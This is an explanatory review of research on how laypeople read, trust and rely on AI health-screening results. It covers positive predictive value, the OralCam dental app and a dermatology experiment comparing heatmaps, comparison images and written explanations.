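# How laypeople read and trust AI health-screening results: text, marked images, heatmaps, comparison pictures and confidence scores

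## What a screening result says, and what trusting it means

AI health-screening systems analyse a photograph, a scan, a sensor recording or a set of answers, and report signs of a possible medical condition. Some give the finding directly to people without medical training (laypeople). A phone app may assess a picture of a mole, and a watch may warn its wearer of high blood pressure. The finding may be a sentence, an outline on the picture, a colour overlay, a row of similar cases or a percentage. Researchers ask how well laypeople understand each form, how much they believe it and whether they act on it. All screening systems make mistakes, so a harder question is whether a given form helps people tell right results from wrong ones or only makes them follow the system more often.

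### Screening and diagnosis

The US Commission on Chronic Illness defined screening as "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" using quick tests. *Screening Transcript*, from a public-health course by the Northwest Center for Public Health Practice, identifies "presumptive" as the important word. A screening test divides people who show no evidence of a disease into those who probably have it and those who probably do not. Those who probably have it then take further tests, and only those tests establish a diagnosis. Screening and diagnosis often use the same procedures. According to *Screening and Diagnostic Testing*, a chapter in an Oregon State University epidemiology textbook, the difference is the context in which they are used.

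AI tools for laypeople don't fit this definition exactly, since someone may open a skin app because a mole has changed. "Screening result" here means a finding about a possible condition in a person who has no diagnosis yet, meant to prompt or rule out a further examination.

A screening result can be a false positive, meaning a positive result in someone who does not have the condition, or a false negative, meaning a negative result in someone who does. The British government's guide *NHS population screening explained* adds that a person with a correct low-chance result can still develop the condition later.

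### Who receives these findings

The Apple Watch can send a screening result to its wearer without going through a clinician. Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025) describes an algorithm that analyses 30 days of data from the optical heart sensor and notifies the wearer if it finds signs of hypertension (high blood pressure). The wearer sees no blood pressure reading. The alert advises people to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and consult a doctor, according to the AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*.

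Chatbots reach more people, but with less control over what people ask them. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. A quarter of them used chatbots to find out what was causing their symptoms, 20% to help understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Among the 34% of adults who used chatbots for health at all, only 5% found the information unhelpful, though most of these users had no independent way to check it.

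Patients also read ordinary medical reports alone. US rules require providers to release test results online as soon as they are available. In a paper that appears in Rutgers' *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026), Jemar Bather and colleagues analysed 2024 national survey data from 4,982 people who had online access to their records and had taken a medical test in the past year. About 69% had looked at results before hearing from a clinician. Of these, 35% said they understood them "very well", 32% "well" and 7% "poorly". *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, Steitz and Everson, 2026) likewise found that about two-thirds of such patients said they understood what they saw. Neither study tested whether patients had understood their results correctly.

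### How often a positive result is correct

Four quantities determine what a positive result means. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags anyway. (Medical papers more often give specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Prevalence is the share of the tested group who have the condition. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of people with a positive result who really have the condition, and it follows from the other three:

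PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 1,000 people use an app with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If 100 of them have the condition, the app flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy users. Half of the 180 warnings are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 50%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have the condition, the app flags 9 of them and 99 healthy users, and the PPV falls to about 8%. The PPV falls because the condition is rarer in the second group, even though the app is just as accurate at detecting the condition and clearing healthy users.

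The Apple Watch hypertension alert shows the same effect with real figures. Its sensitivity is 41.2% and its specificity is 92.3%, so its false positive rate is 7.7%. ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* reports an analysis that applied these values to US adults. Among people under 30, an alert raises the probability of hypertension from 14%, the prevalence in that group, to 47%. The formula gives the same number: (0.412 × 0.14) / (0.412 × 0.14 + 0.077 × 0.86) ≈ 0.47. Among people aged 60 and over, an alert raises the probability from 45% to 81%. Both groups receive the same notification, but for people under 30 it is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

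The absence of a smartwatch alert is also hard to interpret. An older wearer who receives no alert still has a 34% chance of hypertension. The University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension* reports the researchers' warning that people may take the absence of an alert as reassurance and skip a proper cuff measurement.

### Six ways to present a result

When an app finds a mole suspicious, it can give a textual summary, which is a short statement of what it found, such as "this mole has a raised risk of melanoma". A written explanation also gives reasons, such as an uneven border or several colours in the mole. An annotation is a box, outline or label on the image that shows where the finding is.

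A heatmap is a colour overlay showing which parts of the image most influenced the model's output, as estimated by a separate calculation on the model. Heatmaps are easy to misread because a red patch marks an area that influenced the model, which may not contain any disease. Comparison examples are pictures of known cases shown beside the user's own image, such as three confirmed melanomas and three harmless moles.

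A confidence score is a number or word attached to one result to indicate how certain that result is. Its meaning varies between systems, but it is often a probability that the model computes for its own answer. The score is useful only to the extent that the system has good calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. In a well-calibrated system, about 80 of every 100 results with a score of 80% are correct. People can also have poor calibration, as when a layperson feels 90% sure of decisions that are right 60% of the time. A confidence score applies to a single result, whereas a PPV describes all the positive results in a group of people.

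### Understanding, trust and reliance

Researchers can measure understanding by asking questions with right and wrong answers, such as what the system found, what the red area means, and how likely the person is to be ill. They can also ask people how well they think they understood, which is easier but less informative because people tend to overestimate their understanding. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, also distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding how the model behaves. A person may read a heatmap correctly without knowing when the model is likely to fail.

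Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of chatbots and health information, takes this distinction from Lee and See's earlier work on automation. Studies usually measure trust by asking participants to rate it, for example by scoring their agreement with "I trust this system" from one to seven. They measure reliance by what participants do with a particular result.

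A person's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them.

In the standard experiment on reliance, participants look at a case and decide alone, then see the AI's answer and may revise their decision. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction (how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's answer) and the agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the AI's answer). Agreement alone is ambiguous, because it includes participants who had already reached the same answer. In some studies, participants see the AI's answer from the start. This is closer to how people use an app at home, but it leaves no first decision to compare with the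 final one.

### When more trust is an improvement

Neither fraction takes account of whether the AI was right. Adding that gives four cases:

| | The person follows the AI | The person does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. With a skin app, over-reliance could mean ignoring a melanoma because the app rated it harmless. Under-reliance could mean ignoring a correct warning.

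An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an app gives 100 people a yes-or-no answer about a mole, and 80 of the answers are right. With a plain presentation, people follow 60% of both the right and the wrong answers. They make 56 correct decisions, 48 by following right answers and 8 by rejecting wrong ones. A second presentation raises trust, and people follow 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. They make 74 correct decisions, but the number of people who follow a wrong answer rises from 12 to 18. With a third presentation, people follow 90% of the right answers and only 30% of the wrong ones. They make 86 correct decisions, more than the 80 they would make by always following the app.

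The second presentation would look like a success in a study that reported only trust, agreement or final accuracy. Laypeople who judge moles badly do benefit from following a good system more often, but following it more often would make their judgments worse for any patient group or type of lesion where the system does badly. Final accuracy also treats all errors alike, although a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

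To detect the third kind of improvement, researchers have to include wrong AI answers and analyse them separately. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures from Schemmer and colleagues that do this. Relative AI reliance measures whether people who were wrong at first switch to the correct answer when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance measures whether people who were right at first keep their answer when the AI is wrong.

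Both kinds of failure can occur in one experiment, even among clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, describes a randomised study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, in which participants disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to incorrect ones. Explanations do not reliably help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that rules or examples given as explanations often led non-experts to rely on predictions even when these were wrong.

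Image screening suits this kind of research because a biopsy or an expert panel can supply a correct answer to score against, whereas many health questions that people ask chatbots have no single correct answer. A layperson at home doesn't have that answer, and often the only sensible decision is whether to have the finding checked.

### What studies measure and what they leave out

Much of the literature treats trust as something to increase. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, found 20 articles that discussed the need for enough trust to get AI systems adopted. Research on patients tends to do the same. *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Kuppanda, Janda and Caffery, 2026) reviewed 59 studies, mostly surveys, of whether patients would accept the use of AI in reading their scans and photographs. In 49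 of them the AI was hypothetical, meaning that patients saw no AI output or the output did not influence their care. Twenty studies used new, unvalidated questionnaires.

The most consistent finding from 48 studies was that patients want a clinician involved. Kuppanda and colleagues found the same five leading factors in the hypothetical studies and in the ten with real AI, so these attitudes may well carry over to practice. But they excluded chatbots, phone apps and other tools that patients use directly, so it is unclear how far the preference for a clinician applies to people who choose to consult an app.

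Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed 82 user studies of explanations in healthcare AI. Understanding was the most common outcome, measured in 33 studies, but 17 of those relied only on participants' own reports and just two tested it with questionnaires. About 30 studies measured trust. Only two covered reliance, but the review defined it narrowly, as willingness to hand a decision over to the machine. Ten more studies recorded how often people agreed with the AI or how much their views changed after an explanation, and the review classed these as measures of how persuasive the explanation was.

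The participants were mainly medical professionals or trainees in 75 of the 82 studies. This is partly because the reviewers excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as laypeople judging breast cancer predictions. But Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, also say that research on patients' perspectives lags behind research on clinicians.

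General research on reliance often uses lay participants. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that had some objective measure of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used laypeople or paid online workers. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. But the most common settings were education and business, and about half of the studies acknowledged that their participants had no expertise or personal stake in the task. Most also measured reliance in one-off encounters, whereas someone who photographs the same moles every few months has time to form a habit of believing or ignoring the app.

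## OralCam: a dental app that combined all the formats

By 2020 there were more than a thousand oral health apps. They taught people to brush, reminded them to do it or offered general education, but none could examine the user's own mouth. In *OralCam* (2020), Liang, Fan and colleagues described what they believed was the first app to do so. The paper appeared that April in the proceedings of CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. The app checked a phone photo for five conditions and showed the results in every available format except a written explanation: a textual summary, a confidence score in words, annotations, heatmaps and comparison examples.

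### From a photograph to a result

The developers began by interviewing three dentists, who helped them choose five conditions that are common, easy to ignore and visible in a photo: periodontal (gum) disease, caries (tooth decay), soft deposit (plaque), dental calculus (hardened plaque) and discoloration. The dentists wanted the app to be open about its uncertainty because its detection would be imperfect. They also thought that showing people the location of a problem would help gain their trust.

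An OralCam user answers seven questions about habits and medical history, puts in a plastic mouth opener that costs less than a dollar, and takes one or more photos. The user can also draw on a photo to mark pain or bleeding. A neural network combines these inputs and computes a confidence value for each condition. For periodontal disease, caries and calculus, it draws boxes around suspect areas and uses the highest confidence value among the boxes for the whole photo. Soft deposit and discoloration usually spread across the mouth, so the network classifies the whole photo instead of drawing boxes, and a method called Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the areas that influenced the classification.

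The user first sees a short list of conditions, each with its likelihood described in words. Tapping a condition shows its common symptoms, pictures of its typical appearance and advice, such as flossing and brushing twice a day for soft deposit. The developers layered the results to avoid overloading people.

The OralCam researchers trained and tested the network on 3,182 photos that dentists had taken of about 500 hospital volunteers. On the 1,000 test photos, it reached an average AUC of 0.787. This means that the network gives a random photo with a condition a higher confidence value than a random photo without it about 79% of the time. The paper's abstract calls this figure sensitivity, which is a different measure. The network did best on caries, at 0.840, and worst on soft deposit, at 0.742.

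The marks on the image were less reliable. Even at the looser of its two settings, the app boxed only 57% of the areas that dentists had marked. Two dentists rated the discoloration heatmaps 4.04 out of 5 on average, but the soft-deposit heatmaps only 2.94. A user could therefore get a correct label with a mark in the wrong place.

### How two thresholds become three words

Liang and colleagues set two confidence thresholds for each condition instead of a single yes-or-no cutoff. OralCam labels a condition "very likely" if its confidence value is above the high threshold, "likely" if it is between the two, and "unlikely" if it is below the low one. A single high threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more disease, and a single low one would do the reverse. With two, users can concentrate on the confident findings and still learn of the doubtful ones.

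Averaged over the five conditions, the high threshold had a sensitivity of 0.668 and a false positive rate of 0.191, compared with 0.794 and 0.405 for the low threshold. These figures count every photo above each threshold, so the "likely" band, which lies between the two, contains 12.6% of the photos that show the condition (0.794 − 0.668) and 21.4% of those that don't (0.405 − 0.191).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 photos show a condition. "Very likely" appears on 134 of those 200 and on 153 of the other 800, so about 47% of the photos with that label show the condition. "Likely" appears on 25 photos with the condition and 171 without it, so the figure is about 13%. Each percentage comes from applying the PPV formula to one band. The table shows these percentages for all three words, and for a second group in which half of the photos show the condition.

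| Word shown | Share of photos with the condition | Share of photos without it | Chance of the condition at 20% prevalence | Chance of the condition at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 66.8% | 19.1% | 47% | 78% |
| Likely | 12.6% | 21.4% | 13% | 37% |
| Unlikely | 20.6% | 59.5% | 8% | 26% |

On these averages, a "likely" result is evidence against the condition, because photos without the condition get this result more often than photos with it. In the first group, the chance of the condition falls from 20% before the app analyses the photo to 13% after it answers "likely". In the second group, it falls from 50% to 37%. The three words are still in the right order, and the low threshold picks up about an eighth of the affected photos that the high one misses, but "not ruled out" would describe such a finding better than "likely".

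The example is only illustrative because it uses error rates averaged over five conditions. Each condition had its own thresholds and error rates, so the average may not match any of them, and the "likely" band could do better for some. The two prevalences are realistic enough, since 14% of photos in the OralCam dataset showed discoloration and 55% showed periodontal disease. Ehrensperger, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an Intraoral Camera with an AI-Based Application*, put the worldwide prevalence of gingivitis, a milder gum inflammation, at 50% to 100% of adults. The error rates, though, come from photos that dentists took in a hospital, and people photographing themselves at home will probably get worse results.

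### How people read "likely"

Few users would take "likely" to mean 37% or 13%, its values in the worked example at 50% and 20% prevalence. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled studies that asked laypeople to put numbers on such words. On average, "unlikely" meant about 18%, "likely" 72% and "very likely" 84%. In the worked example, the probability behind "very likely" is 6 percentage points below that average at 50% prevalence and 37 points below it at 20%. For "likely", the gaps are 35 and 59 points.

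The average meanings people give to probability words are fairly stable, but individual interpretations vary far more. A table in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which combines several older studies, puts "very likely" at 85%. Andreadis and colleagues found people who took it to mean anything from 20% to 100%. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may use "likely" for any chance of at least 50% and another for at least 75%, and each is fairly consistent over time, so an app can't find a word that suits both.

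In experiments summarised in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people also took the same word for likelihood to mean a higher probability when the event was common. This would help OralCam users a little, since a "likely" finding is more likely to be correct when the condition is common, but they would have to know which conditions are common.

The evidence on severity is less clear. The same summary reports that people read a word as a higher probability when the consequences are severe, if base rates are equal. Andreadis and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction, with "rare" averaging 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones. People may assume that severe events are rarer to begin with.

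Numbers would remove some of this ambiguity, and most people seem to want them. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, who estimated the risk of a "common" side effect at 34% on average, compared with 8% when they saw the equivalent number. For an app like OralCam, the useful number would be the share of "likely" results that are correct among people like the user. The network's confidence value doesn't measure that share, which developers can only find by having dentists examine people who have used the app at home.

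Chatbots that write their own results may create the opposite problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities to these words than people do. If a model also uses the words this way when it writes results, its "likely" means a higher probability than the reader assumes.

### A week with 18 users

Liang and colleagues gave OralCam to 18 people aged 21 to 54, 13 of them engineering or science students. After a tutorial, they used the app on their own phones for a week, about twice on average, then returned for an interview. One aim was to find out what people learned from each format (the text summary, annotations, heatmap and comparison examples) and whether they trusted the results.

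To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants to describe what the app had detected and checked their answers against its output. Nobody had trouble with this. One man correctly reported that he was "likely" to have some deposit on his upper left teeth. An answer like this shows that a participant read the screen, but not what probability he took "likely" to mean or whether he could read a heatmap.

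Trust averaged 4.94 on a scale of one to seven, and 17 of the 18 participants scored above 4. If they gave whole numbers, the scores must add up to 89, so at least 14 people answered exactly 5. Only one person scored 4 or below, yet the paper discusses "participants giving a low trust score". Its example is a man who wanted backing from a regulator or a certified dentist, but a few lines earlier it describes him as trusting the app because it had confirmed his suspicion of calculus. These reservations most likely came from people who broadly believed their results.

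All the participants saw all the formats, so we can't tell from their scores whether the boxes, the heatmaps or the example pictures made any difference. In the interviews, one participant wanted the app to give reasons as well, for instance that an area was caries because of a dark, line-shaped notch. To separate the effects of the formats, researchers would need to vary them in an experiment, as others have done with photographs of moles. For dental X-rays, *Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care* cites a finding that patients identified decay better when an AI had coloured it in than when an arrow pointed to it. This doesn't show whether patients would notice if the colour were in the wrong place.

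The researchers did not plant any wrong results either, but the app made real errors. Two dentists reviewed a set of photos from each participant and rated their agreement with the app at 4.2 and 4.8 out of 7. One noticed that the app had drawn a box for periodontal disease on what was probably a reflection of light, and the other that it had flagged a shadow as soft deposit. Liang and colleagues did not report how much the users who received these results trusted them. With 18 participants, that information could only have hinted at whether people doubted wrong results more than right ones.

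The effect on behaviour was small. Ten participants said they were likely to change how they cleaned their teeth, but only one had done so by the end of the week, by brushing for longer. Sustained use may have a larger effect. *Effects of Mobile-Based AI-Enhanced Health Counseling on Protection Motivation* reports a randomised trial with 98 periodontitis patients, some of whom had three months of AI monitoring. After six months, the monitored patients had improved their self-care and plaque levels more than the control group, and plaque improved most among those who had also received personal counselling. But these patients already had a diagnosis and were in treatment, which gave them more reason to act than a first result from an app would.

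### Results that match what people already believe

In the interviews, trust depended partly on whether a result agreed with what the person already believed. One participant trusted OralCam highly because it matched earlier diagnoses from a dentist. Another, whom the app had flagged for periodontal disease, did not trust it at all: "I visit the dentist regularly and I have a pretty good oral hygiene." Liang and colleagues described the effect as marginal, and the evidence for it is a few comments.

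These reactions can be reasonable. Comparing the app with a dentist's diagnosis is a sensible but limited test. Regular check-ups are some evidence against gum disease, and OralCam did flag many healthy mouths. But Ehrensperger and colleagues note that people often can't tell whether they have gingivitis, and the study does not establish whether the sceptical participant was right.

Larger experiments have since directly tested how people respond when an AI agrees or disagrees with them. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, gave 81 people short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose among three diagnoses. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI symptom checker, that agreed with their choice in half of the cases and contradicted it in the rest. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after a contradiction and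 in 1.2% after agreement. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09.

The researchers see this asymmetry as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief. If people had deferred to the AI, they argue, contradiction should have lowered confidence about as much as agreement raised it. But the small average fall in confidence after contradiction combines two groups. In the 148 cases where people switched, they were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24). In the 176 cases where they kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36. Those who kept their diagnosis presumably found the AI less convincing, so their confidence would be expected to fall only modestly even without any bias.

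The rise in confidence after agreement is harder to dispute. The researchers scripted the recommendations to agree or disagree regardless of the correct diagnosis, so agreement didn't indicate that a participant was right. In screening, someone who wrongly believes a symptom is harmless could become more certain of it in the same way.

Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, studied only advice that contradicted people's own judgment. They asked 494 Americans whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed professional care or could treat himself. A mock symptom checker then recommended the opposite of each person's answer. 77.7% changed their answer, including 19 of the 34 who had been completely certain.

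An expert panel had judged self-care sufficient for this case, and participants followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice. Of the 187 participants who had first chosen professional care, 79.7% followed the correct advice to switch to self-care. Of the 307 who had correctly chosen self-care, 76.5% followed the incorrect advice to seek care. The error was mild, since Kopka and colleagues thought that seeing a doctor about athlete's foot was also acceptable. A single case can't show what people would do if the app missed something serious.

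Average trust in this experiment was about 4.5 out of 7, slightly below OralCam's 4.94, although the two studies used different questionnaires. People can evidently give a middling trust score and still rely very heavily on the AI. The OralCam average is therefore weak evidence of how many users would have acted on a wrong result.

It is unclear how to reconcile these experiments with the OralCam participant who dismissed their result. In both experiments, people judged a stranger's symptoms with little information and nothing at stake. People judging their own mouths can draw on their dental history and may have a reason to prefer one answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could go either way. People might cling harder to an interpretation they hope for or fear, or they might trust their own bodies more than a generic recommendation.

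### Later dental apps

Dental apps since OralCam have mostly used fewer formats, and researchers have focused more on whether people can operate them than on how people read their results. In *Artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application, AICaries, improves at-home dental caries screening in children*, Al-Jallad, Ly-Mapes and colleagues (2022) tested an app that parents use to photograph their children's teeth. The app draws a coloured box around each tooth, green for healthy and orange for "Early Tooth Decay". The 28 parents who completed a two-week home trial rated its usability at 78.4 out of 100, but only 45% of their photos were good enough for assessing decay.

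In one of those photos, the child's lower lip covered part of the upper teeth, and the app marked two healthy teeth as decayed. Before analysing a photo, the app checks only for blur, darkness and brightness, and this photo was clear. A parent who saw the orange boxes would have had little reason to suspect that the lip had caused an error.

TestMyTeeth, an app that looks for plaque, was harder to use. In *Evaluating user perceptions and usability of an AI-powered smartphone application* (2025), Al-Zubaidy, Innes and colleagues surveyed 132 users, who gave the app a median usability rating of 56.2 out of 100. About half had moderate or major difficulty photographing their front teeth. Some doubted they could rely on the results without a professional, as some OralCam users had five years earlier. The survey did not test whether users understood their results or noticed wrong ones.

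*External Validation of an AI mHealth Tool for Gingivitis Detection* describes GumAI, which marks diseased areas of the gum in red and questionable ones in yellow. In a pilot at daycare centres for older adults, a dental surgery assistant went through the marked photo with each person and advised them on cleaning the flagged areas. This kind of help is uncommon. The systematic review *Self-monitoring of Oral Health Using Smartphone Selfie Powered by Artificial Intelligence* covered four studies of AI apps that assess photos of the mouth, and a professional followed up the automatic response in only one of them.

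Newer systems use general-purpose models that can process both images and text. In *OMNI-Dent* (2026), such a model examines phone photos of the teeth taken from several angles, following reasoning instructions written by dental experts. A model of this kind could in principle supply the written reasons that one OralCam participant asked for. Researchers are still measuring how accurate these models are. In *Detecting Dental Caries Using General-Purpose Large Multimodal Models From Oral Photographs*, Moharrami, Asadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether Google's Gemini 3.1, without special training, could detect decay and locate the affected teeth in 1,255 photos.

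## Four formats compared on photographs of moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested each format on its own, unlike the OralCam study. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to judge photographs of moles and showed each person an AI's answers in one of four formats. Some of the AI's answers were wrong, and the researchers analysed those separately.

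*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as "Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people". The detailed figures below come from the December 2025 preprint. Its main results match those given in two accounts of the published article, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

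### How the experiment worked

Participants first read an introduction to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and to the ABCDE rule for recognising it. The letters stand for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter larger than a pencil eraser, and evolution (change over time). After two practice questions with feedback, each person judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole) and rated their confidence in each answer.

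The photographs came from a pool of 82, split evenly between melanomas and nevi and between light and dark skin. Xu and colleagues had trained a neural network to tell the two conditions apart, and it reached about 85% accuracy in testing. For each person, they chose 10 images that the network had classified correctly and 2 that it had actually misclassified, an accuracy of 83.3%.

One group saw only the prediction and the network's confidence. A second group saw a heatmap, made with the Grad-CAM method that OralCam also used. A third saw three similar pictures for comparison, all with the diagnosis the network had predicted. The fourth read a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images and text. The network still made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's label, whether right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for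 that label to a layperson.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some judged each image alone before seeing the answer. Others saw it from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared. The gains and losses below must come from the group that judged alone first. If random assignment split people evenly, that group had about 310 participants, or 78 per format, and each format's results for wrong advice would rest on only about 156 decisions.

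### More accurate, mostly on harmless moles

Participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. They would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI on every image, so on average they relied on it too little.

Almost all of the improvement was on harmless moles (nevi), where accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.553). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. People raised fewer false alarms with the AI, but there is no good evidence that it helped them recognise more melanomas.

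Compared with unaided judgment, accuracy rose by 4.8 points with the prediction alone, 5.5 with heatmaps, 6.3 with comparison examples and 7.7 with written explanations. Each gain was significant (p < 0.001), but the differences between the formats were not. The largest difference was the 2.9-point advantage of written explanations over the prediction alone (p = 0.102). The experiment therefore does not show that any explanation gives laypeople better overall accuracy than the prediction alone.

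Xu and colleagues had trained the network to perform about equally well on light and dark skin, and they report that it also made people's judgments more equal. Without AI, participants were 3.2 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin, and with AI the gap was 1.7 points. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but this does not prove that the gap shrank. The researchers tested the change directly, and the result was not significant (p = 0.356).

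### Right advice and wrong advice

The formats differ more clearly when the results are split by whether the AI was right. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The "weighted result" averages the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong, weighted by the number of images in each group (ten and two).

| Format | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Weighted result | Reported overall gain |
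|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.4 | +5.5 |
| Comparison examples | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +7.7 |

For written explanations, the calculation is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 ≈ 7.7. The weighted results match the reported gains to within rounding, so the overall gains depend heavily on how often the AI was wrong. Written explanations caused the largest loss per wrong answer but still produced an overall gain, because participants saw five right answers for every wrong one.

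The change in accuracy with written explanations did not differ significantly from that with the bare prediction in either column (p = 0.183 when the AI was right, p = 0.108 when it was wrong). The total swing between the two columns did differ significantly. With the bare prediction, the change in accuracy went from +8.6 when the AI was right to −14.6 when it was wrong, a swing of 23.2 points. With written explanations, the swing was 34.5 points, 11.3 points larger (p = 0.032). The swings for heatmaps and comparison examples, 24.8 and 27.9 points, did not differ significantly from that of the bare prediction.

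The main text of the preprint gives 4.8 points (p = 0.035) for the contrast between written explanations and the bare prediction. This equals the difference between their gains when the advice was right, so 11.3 points is the better measure of the difference in swing. The evidence is moderate at best, because the researchers compared three formats with the bare prediction and a strict correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.017.

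A larger swing means that the AI's answers influenced people more. The ratio of losses to gains shows whether people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. With the bare prediction, people lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong for every point they gained when it was right. With each of the other formats, they lost about 1.6. A format that helped people spot the AI's mistakes would have had a clearly lower ratio. Written explanations increased both gains and losses by about half, which is very close to the invented second presentation described earlier, in which people follow the advice more often whether it is right or wrong.

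In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior researcher on the study, saying that wrong advice hurt performance more than right advice helped. That is true per image, but it doesn't mean people found wrong advice more convincing, because people who are right 70% of the time have more correct answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. If unaided accuracy was about 70% on both kinds of image, the 13.4-point gain would be a net correction of 45% of the initially wrong answers, and the 21.1-point loss would be a net loss of 30% of the initially right ones. For the bare prediction, the figures would be 29% and 21%. On this assumption, people in both groups resisted wrong advice somewhat more than right advice, presumably because they could see the mole for themselves.

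Xu and colleagues suggest that apps for the public might favour comparison examples over written explanations because comparing pictures takes active effort. Their results only weakly support this. When the AI was wrong, comparison examples led to smaller losses than written explanations (17.0 against 21.1 points), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.389), and losses were smaller still when people saw only the prediction.

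### How accurate the AI has to be

Since written explanations raise both the gains and the losses, whether they beat the bare prediction depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, they add 4.8 points when the AI is right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it is wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If the AI is right with probability *p*, the two formats give equal accuracy when

4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

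The solution is *p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 58%. If the effects stayed constant, people would make more correct decisions with written explanations than with the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more often than that.

The same method gives the AI accuracy below which each format is worse than no AI. This is 21.1 / 34.5, or about 61%, for written explanations and 14.6 / 23.2, or about 63%, for the bare prediction. At 58% accuracy, people would therefore do better without the AI in either format. By this measure, written explanations do best wherever the AI is worth consulting. This counts in favour of the explanations, but it is also a reason to doubt the measure, since people can also raise their average accuracy by following the AI indiscriminately.

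On a type of lesion where the AI was right only half the time, the same figures imply that accuracy would fall by 3.0 points with the prediction alone and 3.9 points with written explanations. A user with such a lesion could not tell that the app's overall accuracy did not apply to it.

The 58% break-even point is also very imprecise. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the advantage of written explanations runs from −2.4 to +12.6 points when the AI is right and from −13.7 to +1.3 when it is wrong. Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a much higher or lower break-even point, or with none.

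The effects would probably also change with a less accurate AI, because it would make different mistakes. The network in this experiment was fairly good, so its errors may have been on images that were hard to judge. A worse one would also fail on easy images, where people could more easily notice the mistake. Its confidence scores would probably be lower, and people who saw them might follow it less. Written explanations might also change, since a model asked to find signs of melanoma in a plainly harmless mole would have fewer features to describe.

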